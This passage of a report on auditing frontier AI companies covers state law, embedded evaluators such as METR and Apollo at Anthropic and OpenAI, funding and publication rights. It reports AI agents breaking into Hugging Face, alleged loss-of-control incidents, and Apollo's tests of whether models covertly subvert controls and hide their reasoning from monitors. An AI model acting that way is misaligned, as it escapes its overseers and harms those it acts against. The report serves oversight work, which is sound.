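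California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about compliance. The attorney general can penalise a large developer that fails to publish a required document, hides a serious incident, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published framework. The law requires neither approval of the developer's reasoning nor an outside audit, and it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. If the invented company had honestly mistaken 300 rewordings of ten ideas for 300 separate attempts, it would probably have broken no rule, even though its risk estimate would have been 26 times too low.

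A company's duty to follow its published framework gives its promises some legal weight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its framework under both California and EU rules, commits the company to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. California could therefore penalise OpenAI for deploying a model without this document, but would find it harder to penalise the company for writing a weak one.

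Lawsuits can also bring out internal evidence, because courts can order companies to produce it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". One was that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But such evidence usually emerges too late to inform a decision about release.

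SB 53 does not regulate auditors, but two other California bills proposed to do so in their 2025 versions. Under SB 813, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some injury claims. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

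### The White House accord

In late September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could satisfy it by having an evaluator read its safety case for a week or work in its offices for a year.

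### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can differ greatly in what they prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What this takes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold, if the company's information is accurate | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
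| AAL-2 | Whether claims about risk across the company hold, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information and a wider view of the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same over the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper access than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Not yet feasible |

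At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented company could confirm that the filter stopped the 300 logged attempts, but might have to trust the company that the log was complete. An AAL-2 auditor could also investigate whether some of the company's traffic bypasses the filter, which is how Anthropic's filters failed for eleven months. An auditor could rule out a cleverly falsified log only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues envision access that includes the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. They want the amount of access to depend on the scope of the audit and the level sought. They also want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a filter would lapse once the company replaced the model behind it.

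Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies, helped write the proposal. They know the work well, but their organisations would gain influence if auditing became standard.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The laws mainly cover models that a company is about to release or already uses. OpenAI's governance framework likewise covers models it has deployed to outsiders, and only in some cases those it uses internally. The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September 2026 applies earlier, during training, so the decision comes while the company can still change how it trains the model.

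It also changes the evidence a reviewer needs. The finished model can't be tested yet, so the case has to depend on training records, tests of intermediate versions called checkpoints, and the systems that monitor the model during training. A reviewer also needs to know what would make OpenAI stop the run.

OpenAI imposed this requirement on itself and can withdraw it. It would be harder to withdraw quietly if OpenAI wrote it into its framework under SB 53, since California requires companies to publish and justify any material change to that document.

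### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The two companies have given this access in different ways.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but generally tries to share it when an assessment really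 needs it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Anthropic first announced that SecureBio was in the lowest tier, but Soni, in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, notes that the company later deleted this from its post, so it is unclear whether SecureBio can publish a critical review without permission.

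OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It said each would get access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access to the underlying data |
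|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Broad, with the exclusions above |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Not specified |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
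| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As the assessment requires |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | As the assessment requires |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | As the assessment requires |

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI seem best placed to trace a safety case back to its data. SecureBio's task is most like a conventional review because it starts from a finished chapter. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, but that doesn't necessarily mean the assessors will review those cases.

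Apollo's assignment is nevertheless close to a review of one. Its team of six has four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a search of internal use that finds no attempts proves much less if models can hide such reasoning. Most of Anthropic's reassuring labels similarly depend on its models lacking covert capabilities. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth claim before relying much on the third.

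### Who pays and who chooses

METR is unusually strict about funding. It states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments. Donors fund it, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, so the regulator and the companies are drawing on the same small group of experts.

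Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access and no settled way to fund them.

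The comparison with accountants is only partly reassuring. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors must follow standards and answer to a regulator. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when its clients consider AI safe.

An evaluator that works for free is still under pressure, because the company decides who gets access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

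METR has still published findings unfavourable to its hosts. In May 2026 it criticised Anthropic's staff survey, and in November it said Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

Bias would more likely affect what METR leaves out, which is harder for readers to detect. METR admitted that the need for good relationships had affected its Frontier Risk Report. METR set a high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but dropping only the unflattering ones makes the companies look better than they are.

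A regulator could weaken this pressure by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on all developers. The evaluator would then risk nothing by offending the company it assesses. Brundage and colleagues also suggest smaller steps, such as standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers.

### Who can block publication

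METR's right to publish has varied between projects. Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review of its misalignment section, but the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no such right. METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as notice. However, each company could still avoid an unwelcome result by withdrawing silently at an earlier stage.

The new agreements are stronger on paper. Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team. It can only require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what was redacted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

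Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the team ran a test twice and reported only the better result. If Apollo can't find the other run in the records and OpenAI declines to attest, the public will learn that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. METR learned some of the most important facts in its reviews of Anthropic by questioning the company, so this restriction could matter a good deal.

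These terms followed a dispute. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve full reports.

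A company can also influence a report without having a veto. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had affected their judgement.

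### The case for secrecy and the case against

Developers have commercial and security reasons to limit what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of training and computing power among commercially sensitive information. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

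Staff are less likely to admit a problem in front of a colleague, so having employees watch the interviews would defeat much of their purpose. METR has asked for private interviews. There are other ways to prevent leaks. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, under which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

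Better security can persuade a company to show an evaluator more, but it doesn't help the public check the evaluator's conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR listed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves one of the main reasons the acceleration might stop.

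Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR, where she works, wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on every difficult question. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. She also argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mostly from what they publish, since sharing such details privately is legally and socially difficult.

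Developers fear this last benefit, because the detail that lets a competitor copy a safeguard may also help it train a better model. But a questionnaire, the number of distinct ideas in a set of test attempts, or a count of excluded results would rarely help a competitor, and METR needed little more than that to criticize the staff survey. For evidence that must stay secret, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In the EU, the Commission can already demand such evidence from the developer.

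Cotra also doubts that verification is the right goal yet. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do. The vagueness is an obstacle, but reviewers can report it as a fault. One team did this when it found no definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's safety case. A regulator that can reject a safety case could then require the developer to state a claim precise enough to test.
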